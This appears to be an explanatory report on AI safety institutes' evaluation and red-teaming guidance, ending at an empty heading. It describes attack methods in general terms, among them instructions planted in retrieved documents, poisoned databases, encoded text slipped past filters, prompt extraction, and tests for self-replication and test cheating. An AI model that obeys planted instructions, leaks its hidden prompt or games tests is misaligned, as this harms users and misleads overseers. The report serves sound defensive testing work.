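# Evaluation and red-teaming guidance from national AI safety institutes

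## Who publishes this guidance, and what kinds of test does it cover?

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI systems and develop methods for testing them. Governments began to set them up in late 2023, and the institutes have since published guidance on two related activities. Evaluation is planned testing of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Red-teaming is testing from an attacker's point of view to find weaknesses. Most of the guidance described here comes from Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is mostly voluntary for companies and independent testers.

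### The institutes

The UK and the US each created an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of that month's UK-hosted AI Safety Summit, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was renamed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the abbreviation UK AISI fits both names. It writes guidance, builds testing software and tests models, in some cases before their developers release them.

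The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Until June 2025 it was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, then turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) said would stay within the agency. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This last change is partly one of vocabulary. The 2025 announcement gave the centre the job of helping to secure "commercial AI systems", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". "SI-driven uplift" in a recent NIST title can therefore be read as uplift from AI.

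CAISI's listed tasks include writing guidelines, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems. NIST's news list for the centre includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a few months later.

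Japan founded its institute in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five public research and technical organisations. The secretariat sits in one of the five, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The institute described the same arrangement in July 2026 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). In *Trends and risk of AI and how to mitigate them* (2025), Kazuaki Nimura, a chief researcher in the secretariat, lists five teams there (strategy and planning, technology, framework, standards and security) and notes that many of the staff are on secondment from government and private companies. Japan's Cabinet Office considers the institute's budget and staff far smaller than those of its British and American counterparts.

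That may be one reason why written guides make up so much of Japan's output. The institute also has software, called the AI Safety Evaluation Environment. In April 2026, it reported on a task force that had spent the year looking for the software's shortcomings and planning new functions (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The institute's testing of models is less developed. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) still listed in-house evaluation capability as a future direction, although Japan leads the joint-testing track of the international network that all four countries' institutes belong to.

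In Singapore, three organisations share the work, and outsiders often confuse them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute is a research body, a role the government gave in 2024 to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, wrote the country's main testing guide, the Starter Kit. The AI Verify Foundation is a non-profit that IMDA set up in 2023 to look after open-source testing tools. The Foundation's *Resource Library* offers two of these tools, AI Verify and Project Moonshot, alongside IMDA's Starter Kit, which helps to explain the confusion. Companies that follow the Starter Kit may well use the Foundation's software to do so.

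### The kinds of test

Suppose a bank puts a customer-service chatbot on its website. It pays a developer for access to a language model, then adds written instructions, documents about fees and mortgages, a connection to customers' accounts, and a filter that blocks certain answers. The model is the trained network the developer supplies, and the system is the complete chatbot that customers use. A test of one can miss faults in the other. The chatbot may reveal a stranger's balance because the bank set up the account connection badly, even if the model contains no customer data. The model may also be able to write excellent phishing emails, all of which the filter blocks.

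A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which testers run in the same way on different models. The bank might write 400 questions about its fees, each with a known answer, and count how many each of two candidate models gets right. This takes little work and gives results that are easy to compare, but they are narrow. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what the bank cares about. A high score on fee questions is weak evidence that the chatbot will deal sensibly with a customer who has just lost their savings to a fraudster.

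The score also depends on the testing conditions. If the bank words its instructions in a way that suits one model, and the other does badly only for that reason, the comparison is misleading. Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can really do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links the institutes. Its July 2026 document, *Best Practice*, says that scoring must always be the same for every model, but that prompts can differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do.

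Some questions, such as how to dispute a payment, have many acceptable answers, and reading them all takes staff time. The bank can have a second large language model (LLM) mark the answers against a rubric, a written scale that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each mark. This method is called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge may be consistently too lenient or too harsh, so the Network wants evaluators to compare its marks with human marks on a representative sample. If the judge passes 90 out of 100 answers and the bank's staff pass only 75 of the same 100, the judge is too lenient and the chatbot's published score is too high.

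Red-teaming has no fixed set of items. A tester might tell the chatbot to ignore its instructions and list another customer's payments. If the chatbot refuses, the tester might try the request in another language, spread it over ten innocent-looking messages, or hide it in a document that the chatbot will later retrieve. Each attempt builds on the last. The exercise produces a list of weaknesses, the steps that exposed them, and a plan for repairs. Because the attempts differ between exercises, red-team results are much harder to compare than benchmark scores. Testers may also find no weaknesses simply because they were not very good at attacking the system.

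A safeguard test examines the measures that stop users from getting harmful help. For the bank, it might measure how often the chatbot explains how to disguise the source of laundered money, first to people who ask outright and then to people who use known tricks for getting round refusals. The Network's document groups safeguard testing and red-teaming together as adversarial probing, and notes that testers can automate parts of it, such as checks on refusals. It is practical to keep safeguard tests separate from capability tests because safeguard tests need the safeguards on, while capability tests may need them off. If a model refuses to explain money laundering, a tester may not be able to tell whether it *could*. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record which setting they used and why.

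In an uplift study the people are what the tester measures. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated alternative, so in the simplest case

uplift = success rate with the AI system − success rate with the alternative.

An uplift study might have 60 volunteers try to get past a mock version of the bank's identity checks with the model's help, and 60 others try with internet search alone. If 24 of the first group and 15 of the second succeed, the rates are 40% and 25%, and the uplift is 15 percentage points. This result depends on what the second group is allowed to use. With no help at all, fewer of them would probably succeed, and the same model would seem more dangerous. These studies are slower and more expensive than a benchmark because they need many participants and a safe stand-in for the harmful task. But they come closer to showing what a government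 wants to know about weapons or hacking, which is whether the model changes what people can do.

The Network's document distinguishes two further kinds of test. An agentic evaluation tests an AI system that uses tools over many steps, such as the chatbot if the bank let it move money between accounts. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when nobody is trying to make it do so, such as how often the chatbot recommends the bank's most expensive loan.

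The evaluation log is the stored record of a test run. The Network wants it to include the inputs and outputs, any actions the model took in its test environment, and the judge's own record if a model did the marking. Alongside the log, evaluators should record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. If a bank's chatbot scores lower in March, the bank can use these records to find out whether the developer changed the model, a colleague changed the prompt, or the judge began marking more strictly, which it couldn't do from the average score alone.

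### Guides, software, test reports and blog posts

"Guidance" covers four kinds of publication, which bind testers to different degrees. Methodological guides, such as Japan's two guides and the NIST drafts, set out what testers should do and can be used to judge their work.

Software tools implement such advice, partly through their default settings. Inspect, from UK AISI, and Moonshot, from the AI Verify Foundation, both send test items to models, handle errors, store logs and include public benchmarks. Testers who use them get orderly records with little effort, but they still have to judge whether a benchmark suits their purpose, because a badly designed test will produce equally orderly records.

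A test report describes what an institute did on one occasion. The best-known examples are the joint reports by UK AISI and US AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both published in late 2024. Such reports are not instructions, though other testers may copy the methods in them. Readers can also use them to compare an institute's practice with its advice.

Blog posts on method are the least formal kind of guidance, though some serve as guides. The Network's document refers readers to a post on UK AISI's blog for detail on capability elicitation, and to an article on the American institute's research blog for detail on how models cheat in tests. Such posts can appear quickly and go into specifics. But they are usually published without public comment or a version number, so a tester who claims to have followed one may find it hard to show which text they used.

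### The main documents and their current versions

The Japan AI Safety Institute revises its guides in numbered versions. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) sets out what to examine, under headings such as privacy protection, robustness and control of toxic output (there were ten in 2025). The current Japanese text, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), lists a revision in March 2025 for models that handle images as well as text, and another on 7 July 2026 for AI agents. The institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) explains how to organise an attack exercise. Version 1.10, from March 2025, added a worked example on a system that, like the bank's chatbot, looks up documents before it answers. The institute's page for this guide showed no newer version in August 2026. A table in Nimura's slides seems to swap the two guides' descriptions. A third guide,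 *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector*, adapts the evaluation guide for firms with few specialists.

The American documents are mostly drafts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second draft of AI 800-1. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), AI 800-1 is for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened AI 800-2 for comment in January 2026. The centre's news list, which runs to November 2026, shows no final version of either, and the Network's July 2026 document still links to the first draft of AI 800-2. A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark results. The newest item, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened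 a draft on uplift studies for comment on 24 November. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers a more general draft on evaluating AI applications in different fields.

The UK's two main guides are *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a government paper published days before the 2023 summit, and UK AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, from February 2025. Singapore's Starter Kit was open for public consultation until 25 June 2025. The AI Verify Foundation now lists it as released, with five risks to test for: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

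| Document | Publisher | Version and date | Status | Intended reader | Tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | October 2023 | Final | Developers of the most capable models | Model evaluation and red-teaming, among other safety practices |
| AI 800-1, misuse risk | NIST (US AISI) | Second draft, January 2025 | Draft | Foundation-model developers | Tests for misuse risk |
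| Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards | UK AISI | February 2025 | Final | Developers and evaluators of such models | Safeguard tests |
| *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology* | Japan AI Safety Institute | 1.10, March 2025 | Final, open to revision | Developers and providers of AI systems | Red-teaming of systems built on language models |
| Starter Kit | IMDA, listed by the AI Verify Foundation | Consultation to June 2025, since released | Final | Businesses with LLM-based applications | System tests for five risks |
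| AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | NIST (CAISI) | First draft, January 2026 | Draft | Technical staff at deployers, developers and outside evaluators | Automated benchmarks |
| AI 800-3, statistics | NIST | Early 2026 | Final | Evaluators, buyers and developers | Analysis of benchmark results |
| Healthcare evaluation guide | Japan AI Safety Institute | April 2026 | Final | Health-sector firms with few experts | System evaluation |
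| *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives* | Japan AI Safety Institute | 1.20, July 2026 | Final, open to revision | Developers and providers of AI systems | System evaluation, including agents |
| *Best Practice* on automated evaluation | The Network | July 2026 | Final | Third-party evaluators | Automated capability tests of models |
| SP 2400-801, uplift | NIST (CAISSI) | First draft, November 2026 | Draft, comments to 22 February 2027 | Evaluators who run uplift studies | Uplift studies |

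The Starter Kit and the Japanese guides, which deal with finished systems, would help the bank most. The British and American documents on misuse mainly concern the bank's supplier, the company that trained the model.

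## What did the UK ask of AI developers in 2023?

In September 2023 the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI developers to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government published the answers on 27 October, along with its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the oldest document in the table above. The paper lists suggestions for a handful of companies and was meant to help outsiders read the policies and "better understand what good policy might look like". The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced UK AISI on 26 October, but it did not exist yet.

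In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government welcomed work on voluntary measures that companies could take "at pace and on an interim basis" while understanding of the technology was still developing. The October paper was also provisional. The government offered it as a "potential menu" for "a very small number" of developers at the cutting edge, and warned that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted".

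Six of the menu's nine areas match promises that leading companies made at the White House in July 2023: model evaluation and red-teaming, reporting and information sharing, security, channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, ways to identify AI-generated material, and research on risks. The British government added misuse monitoring, controls on training data, and what it called responsible capability scaling. Under this approach, a company decides in advance how much risk from a model it will accept and which protections it will add at each level. It also prepares to pause if a model reaches one of those levels before the protections are in place.

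### What to test, and when

The evaluation part asks developers to test for four kinds of problem. The first is dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, deceiving people, and helping someone build a biological, chemical or radiological weapon. The second is controllability problems, where a model uses its abilities in ways that neither its users nor its developers want, for instance by copying itself to other computers. The other two are societal harms, such as bias, and weaknesses in the system's security.

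The government spread these tests over the whole life of a model. Its advice on reporting follows roughly the same calendar:

| Stage | What to test | What to tell the government |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier or similar models, to see how dangerous capabilities grow with size | The planned model, its data and computing power, the tests to come, the dangerous capabilities expected, and why the risk is acceptable |
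| During training and fine-tuning | The model itself, at checkpoints that the developer may fix in advance | Significant changes, test results, and whether any new dangerous capability came as a surprise |
| Before release | The finished model, more intensively if the release is riskier | Test methods and results, remaining risks, safeguards, and plans for monitoring |
| After release | The model again, at regular intervals and after major updates | Security and safety incidents, including near misses |

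Developers should also require firms that deploy their models, such as the bank with the chatbot, to run tests suited to their own setting, and should give those firms the information they need to do so.

The paper is most concrete about outside testers. It asks developers to let independent evaluators in, especially before release, and to give them:

- enough time, and more of it as models become riskier or more complex;
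- a secure way to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of data;
- versions of the model without its safety measures;
- related models of different sizes, with the developer's internal measurements;
- where possible, every component of the finished system, including its filters.

Each item addresses something a tester could otherwise miss. A tester who sees only the finished product, which refuses some requests, learns little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The paper says evaluators should be free to discuss their results unless that would spread dangerous or proprietary information. To protect the developer, it also suggests that testers could be limited to an interface that prevents copying the model if security is in doubt.

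The practices are written as instructions, but the explanations beneath them mostly use "could", "may" and "where possible". "Give external evaluators sufficient time" does not specify a number of days. One of the firmest lines on testing is "Only release models after they have been through security evaluations", which appears in the security section. The government conceded that for many properties of models "there do not yet exist accepted evaluation methods".

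### What to tell governments, other parties and the public

Governments should receive the fullest information, because developers know far more about their models than the officials who oversee them. Before training, this information includes the maximum computing power a company plans to use, where it is located and who provides it. An incident report could give the dates, the harm done, the people and models involved, and how the company might have prevented the incident.

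Other recipients get less information than governments. Outside evaluators may need much of what governments see, but the company can decide case by case. Rival developers could receive lessons from risk assessments and some details of incidents, and customers should learn which uses break the rules. The public gets general summaries, often in a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, test results and limits. Companies should leave out commercial secrets and detailed techniques for drawing out dangerous capabilities.

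The paper lists what a company could disclose about its evaluation at release: the time and resources it spent, the testers' expertise and independence, the access they had, and the limitations it expects in the tests. This list is the closest the paper comes to a reporting standard, and a reader could use the disclosures to tell a serious test from a token one.

The paper refers throughout to "relevant government authorities" but says these "may still be under development", so a company that wanted to file a pre-training report in October 2023 had no obvious place to send it.

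### What the companies published

The UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's web page of company policies also lists Inflection. The companies do not seem to have worked from a common form. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) refers to a request about seven areas, while Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* covers nine. Anthropic's response also repeats a letter of 5 October, three weeks before the government's paper came out.

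On testing, OpenAI (2023) mostly described what it had already done with GPT-4. Outside red-teamers had examined whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, what risks came from connecting it to tools, and whether it could replicate itself. In the weapons test, they asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. This resembles an uplift study, but OpenAI did not state the number of participants or questions. OpenAI also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to test self-replication, and ARC found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at it.

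Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* also reports a test by ARC, along with one by a Stanford University benchmarking project and a contract with an unnamed third party to look for misuse relevant to national security. Google DeepMind tested its models at several checkpoints and had its own red teams, but was still designing tests for dangerous capabilities. It gave the fullest account of why such testing is hard, explaining, for example, that deciding what score makes a model safe enough to release is a value judgement.

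The developers' answers were less detailed on reporting than on other topics. OpenAI pointed to its system cards, which it publishes with new systems, and Google DeepMind pointed to its model cards. Neither company promised to report to a government before training a model.

### How independent reviewers scored the answers

A group of 15 researchers compared the six companies' policies with the government's paper. As Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues explain in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, they broke the paper down into 42 practices and gave each company 2 points for a practice it met, 1 for a "maybe" and 0 for a failure. At least two people assigned or checked every score. The maximum was 84 points, and the results as percentages were:

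| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

The article doesn't score evaluation and reporting separately, but its remarks suggest that reporting was a weakness. None of the companies did particularly well on sharing information with governments. Amazon lost points for not mentioning model cards or third-party audits, and even Anthropic needed to share more with outside auditors and officials. The reviewers did not single out evaluation for praise or criticism.

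These percentages can hide poor evaluation and reporting. Evaluation has four of the 42 practices and reporting three, fewer together than security's eight, so a company could do badly on both and still score over 80%. The reviewers also treated the list as best practice that companies "should be following", although the government had said in its press release that best practices "have not yet been established". They scored documents, some of which the companies had drafted before the list appeared. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, instead scored what companies had publicly shown they did to keep their July 2023 promises, and found large differences between companies.

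The most common gap in 2023 was capability scaling, where only Anthropic had published a policy. OpenAI published one in December, according to *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit METR (formerly ARC's evaluation team), now lists twelve such policies. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

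### Which requests survived into 2024

Two texts from 2024 covered some of what the UK had asked of developers in 2023. In February, the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explained how the new institute would test models itself. In May, 16 companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later.

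| Request in October 2023 | UK AISI's approach, February 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Kept, with chemical, biological and cyber risks first | Kept, as red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" |
| Test for societal harms | Kept | Reduced to research on societal risks |
| Test throughout a model's life | Before and after release | Kept for risk assessment, but "as appropriate" before and during training |
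| Use outside evaluators | The institute is one | Kept, partly "as appropriate" |
| Give evaluators fine-tuning access and models without safeguards | Absent | Absent |
| Report to government before training | Absent | Absent |
| Report incidents to government | Absent | Absent |
| Publish capabilities and limits | The institute publishes selected results | Kept |
| Set risk thresholds and prepare to pause | Absent | Kept and strengthened |
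| Audit training data | Absent | Absent |

The Seoul text makes firmer commitments than the menu, but on fewer topics. Its signatories made voluntary promises to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The wording on outside scrutiny is much weaker. Companies will explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. More detailed information goes to trusted actors such as a company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered. For OpenAI and Anthropic that is the United States, so the text gave UK AISI no particular claim to see their more detailed information.

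The missing access terms mattered because UK AISI depended on companies' goodwill. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the Bletchley summit, records that governments and developers backed joint work on testing new models. But Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to early testing had not yet given the institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Some later practice went further than either 2024 text. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that by September 2025 Anthropic had given government researchers non-public versions of its models at several stages of development. But the same article reports that the company released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first.

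UK AISI also planned to use methods that the 2023 paper had barely mentioned, including tests of AI agents and uplift studies. Its red-teamers would first use the results of automated tests to decide what to investigate.

### What was missing as a guide to method

The 2023 paper names subjects for testing, but a tester could not run an evaluation from it because it has no test items, scoring rules or advice on how hard to try to draw out a capability. It also sets no minimum for testers' time or access. One developer could give an outside team two days with the public version of a model, while another gives a team two months with the safeguards removed. Both would have allowed independent evaluation, and both might announce that the testers found nothing dangerous, though the second team's result would be far stronger evidence.

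The part on capability scaling sets out the good principle that risk thresholds should rest on observations so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed them. But the paper never turns its own example, a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud", into a test, so two careful observers could easily disagree about what counts as "significantly".

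Statistics are absent too: the paper has nothing on how many questions to ask, how often to repeat a test, or how to express uncertainty. UK AISI's early results show why this matters. The UK AI Safety Institute reported that the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. If the questions were a random sample of the subject, the usual margin of error around 60% would be

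1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 101) ≈ 0.096,

or nearly 10 percentage points either way. The rise is far too large to be an accident of which questions the institute chose. A difference of five points between two new models could well be one, and the institute gave no margin that would warn a reader of this. In fairness, it described these studies as demonstrations for the summit, not as robust research.

The paper lists what reports might contain, but it has no template, no required fields, and no request for the prompts, settings and repeated runs that another team would need to check a result. UK AISI did not fill this gap in February 2024, when it wrote that there were "virtually no established standards of best practice" and kept the details of its own methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. That is a reasonable ground for withholding test questions, since a developer could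 train a model on them, but a weaker one for withholding sample sizes or scoring rules. UK AISI later made its testing software, Inspect, public.

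## How does Japan's guide tell a red team to work?

Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* consists mostly of a 15-step procedure that takes a company from a first proposal to a check that its fixes worked. The UK's 2023 paper gave testers subjects to cover but no procedure. The Japan AI Safety Institute published version 1.00 of the guide in September 2024. Planning and carrying out attacks takes a lot of expertise, so for version 1.10, in March 2025, the institute tried the method on a real system and used the results to write an annex of practical advice and a set of sample documents. The samples are available only in Japanese.

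The guide is mainly for managers who build or provide systems based on language models, and for the executives above them. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants them to test the whole system, not just the model.

### Fifteen steps and their paperwork

The guide's 15 steps fall into three stages: planning and preparation (steps 1 to 5), planning and conducting attacks (6 to 10), and reporting and improvement (11 to 15). Most steps produce a document or record.

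| Step | Task | Documents and records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide to hold the exercise and form a red team | Proposal with purpose, target system, schedule, team and cost |
| 2 | Find money, people and tools | Staffing decisions, and a contract with any outside testers |
| 3 | Plan the exercise | Red-teaming plan, drawing on system and network diagrams |
| 4 | Prepare the test environment | Advance notice to departments that the attacks may affect |
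| 5 | Agree what to do if something goes wrong | Escalation procedure, with criteria for stopping |
| 6 | Develop risk scenarios | Diagram of information flows, required safety levels, list of risk scenarios |
| 7 | Develop attack scenarios | List of attack scenarios |
| 8 | Attack | Written procedure and result for each attack |
| 9 | Keep records | Tool logs, attack inputs, screenshots of successes |
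| 10 | Clean up | Notice that the attacks are over, with a request to close test accounts and restore defences |
| 11 | Analyse the results | None of its own |
| 12 | Report what happened | Results report |
| 13 | Assess what it means for the business | Final report |
| 14 | Plan repairs | Improvement plan, approved by management |
| 15 | Check the repairs | Progress reports to management |

The institute provides samples of the most difficult of these documents: a workbook for steps 6 to 8, a results report and a final report.

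The attackers write the results report. It gives the date, the starting conditions, the routes into the system and the scenarios they tried. For each successful attack, they add its aim, the exact input and response, why they counted it as a success, the risk it creates, and whether the system's operators noticed. The manager responsible for the system then writes the final report, which estimates the damage to the business and proposes repairs. A manager anxious to launch on time can play down a risk there, but has less room to change the record of what happened. The two roles still overlap, because the same manager checks the results report for factual errors.

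### Who tests, and when

A red team normally has attack planners, who design and carry out the attacks, and experts on the system or its field of use. The planners need to know conventional computer security as well as attacks on AI, and they must be independent of the managers whose system they test. For a medical application, the experts might be doctors, pharmacists, nurses or lawyers. The company's security, computing and risk departments also contribute, and an executive oversees the exercise.

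A company without skilled attackers can hire them. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a contract that protects confidential information, forbids subcontracting and allows audits where necessary.

The first exercise should come before release, and ideally the red team starts analysing risks while the system is still being designed. After release, the company should repeat the exercise periodically and when something important changes, such as the system's instructions, its defences or the data it receives. The guide does not set an interval.

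The team also decides how much the attackers may know. In a black-box test they know nothing about the system's internal workings, like most outside attackers. In a white-box test they have its design, and in a grey-box test they have part of it. A bank that rents its chatbot's model from a developer can usually test the model only as a black box, but can run white-box tests on the parts it built itself. Attacking the live chatbot gives the most realistic results but may disrupt service for customers. A test copy is safer, but may behave differently.

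### From the system's structure to an attack

A risk scenario describes where a threat could arise in a system and what damage it could do. The red team derives each scenario from the system's structure, how the system uses its model, the information that needs protection, and a list of "evaluation perspectives".

This list comes from Japan AISI's companion *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*. Version 1.10 of that guide also discusses who should evaluate a system and when, and treats red-teaming as one technical method alongside testing with tools. Its ten perspectives are based on six principles: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Red teams must address seven of the ten perspectives in their scenarios.

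Before writing the scenarios, the company decides how demanding to be on each perspective. The sample final report from the Japan AI Safety Institute does this for a chatbot that helps a company's own employees with security work:

| Perspective | Red team must cover it? | Level required | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | Yes | High | Staff may need facts about hacking, but not about weapons of mass destruction |
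| Misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | Yes | High | A false answer could cause a security incident at a customer |
| Fairness and inclusion | Yes | Low | Customers do not receive the output directly |
| High-risk and unintended use | Yes | Low | Only employees use the chatbot |
| Privacy protection | Yes | Medium | The documents may include some personal information, but not the most sensitive kinds |
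| Security | Yes | High | The documents include company secrets |
| Explainability | No | Medium | Staff need to see which passages an answer came from |
| Robustness | Yes | Medium | The chatbot should cope with unexpected input |
| Data quality | No | High | Company rules keep certain data out of the database |
| Verifiability | No | High | The company must be able to investigate incidents |

How a system uses its model affects how much harm an attack can do. If the bank's chatbot only displays text, a bad output may mislead or offend a customer. If the chatbot also turns customers' questions into database commands, a bad output could expose or alter their records. If it reads web pages, an attacker can plant instructions in one, and if it keeps learning from conversations, an attacker can feed it bad examples.

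Different people fill in different columns of the scenario worksheet in the annex to the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide. The attack planners identify weak points and possible attacks. Data scientists and the computing and security departments judge how feasible each attack is and what it would do to the system. The system's manager, the field experts and the risk department estimate the harm to the business. After a joint discussion, the red team's leader rates the overall risk and chooses which scenarios to test.

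The attack planners then turn each chosen risk into attack scenarios, which cover up to three stages. First, the attacker gets a harmful input past the system's checks or into a document that the system reads. Next, the model produces a harmful output. Finally, that output gets past any further checks and reaches a place where it does damage.

The red team first attacks the model alone, using automated tools to send it many known attack prompts. This quickly shows where the model may be weak. The tools wrongly count many failed attacks as successes, so experts check the promising results by hand. They then adapt the attacks that work to the particular system and try them on the whole system, adjusting their approach as it responds. AI agents can help by generating new attacks, but an expert has to give them a goal and a strategy. The guide's list of tools includes Moonshot and Inspect, along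 with products from Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta.

### How the team ranks its findings

The Japan AI Safety Institute offers a simple scoring method in the annex, and companies may use their own instead:

risk score = impact on the system (1 to 3) + feasibility of the attack (1 to 3).

An impact of 3 means, for example, that the whole system stops or confidential information leaks directly. A feasibility of 3 means that an attacker needs no special knowledge and can use common tools.

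| Score | Rank | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | High | Fix the current system |
| 3 or 4 | Medium | Fix the current system, or wait until its next replacement |
| 2 | Low | Nothing in the current system |

Adding the two scores is easy, but it lets low feasibility offset severe impact. A leak of every customer's records that only an expert could cause would score 3 + 1 = 4, the same as a minor fault that anybody could trigger. The bank could leave both unfixed until it replaced the chatbot, which seems unwise for the leak.

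### The worked example

The chatbot in the sample documents uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches a company's internal documents, then gives the model the employee's question and the passages it found. The institute chose this design because Japanese companies are likely to adopt it. The company in the example was already using the chatbot, so the test took place after release.

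The Japan AI Safety Institute's sample final report assigns roles to 17 people, eight of them on the red team, and has a schedule that runs over four months. So that some attacks would succeed, the institute assumed that someone had filed a confidential document in the wrong place and that an attacker had slipped a contaminated document into the database.

The team developed seven risk scenarios:

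- malicious prompts make the chatbot leak secrets or misbehave;
- false material in the database distorts its answers;
- an attacker overloads it;
- it produces harmful answers;
- it shows employees documents that they have no right to open;
- an administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake, and employees read it;
- garbled input makes it unstable.

The team wrote three attack scenarios for each scenario, one for each stage of an attack, and then wrote 70 procedures from the 21 attack scenarios. It dropped the scenario about employees' access rights because the test environment did not manage access rights, so an attacker had nothing to bypass. This left 61 procedures, and the team revised or added others as it went along. It also tried about 10,000 prompts on the model alone.

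| Procedures | Number run | Successes or possible successes |
|---|---|---|
| Written in advance | 61 | 4 |
| Revised during the exercise | 12 | 1 |
| Added during the exercise | 27 | 2 |

Three of the seven successes came from attacks that the team changed or invented while testing. This lends some support to the institute's advice that automated tools are not enough and that experts should adapt their attacks to what they see.

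The seven successful attacks exploited three weaknesses. Users could override some of the chatbot's instructions, and in one case got encoded text past its output filter (medium risk). The chatbot treated documents marked as confidential like any others, so an employee could ask for their contents (medium risk). Users also seemed able to make the chatbot reveal part of its hidden instructions (low risk). The proposed repairs include separating users' text from the system's instructions, scanning documents for confidentiality marks on upload, and blocking requests for the hidden instructions. The final report concludes that the system was robust overall and needed no urgent repairs.

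That conclusion depends heavily on the ratings. In the planning worksheet, the Japan AI Safety Institute rated the mistaken upload of a restricted document high for both impact and feasibility, a score of 6. The final report lowers both ratings to medium, a score of 4, without giving a reason and after attacks of this kind had succeeded. If either rating had been one level higher, the rank would have been high and the company would have had to fix the current system. Elsewhere, a medium impact and a low feasibility are mistakenly scored as 4 instead of 3, but the rank is medium either way.

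The example covers the seven perspectives unevenly. The main guide makes all seven compulsory, but the worksheet greys out fairness and high-risk use because the company required only a low level of each. Misinformation has a high required level, but the team did not check whether the chatbot's answers were true. The final report leaves that check to the employees who use the answers.

The exercise is good evidence that the chatbot would reveal a misfiled secret, but because the documents were planted, it doesn't show how often employees misfile secrets. According to a note in the sample, a real report need not include these conditions. But if a real red team did plant documents, the report's readers would need to know.

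### Pass marks, sample sizes and uncertainty

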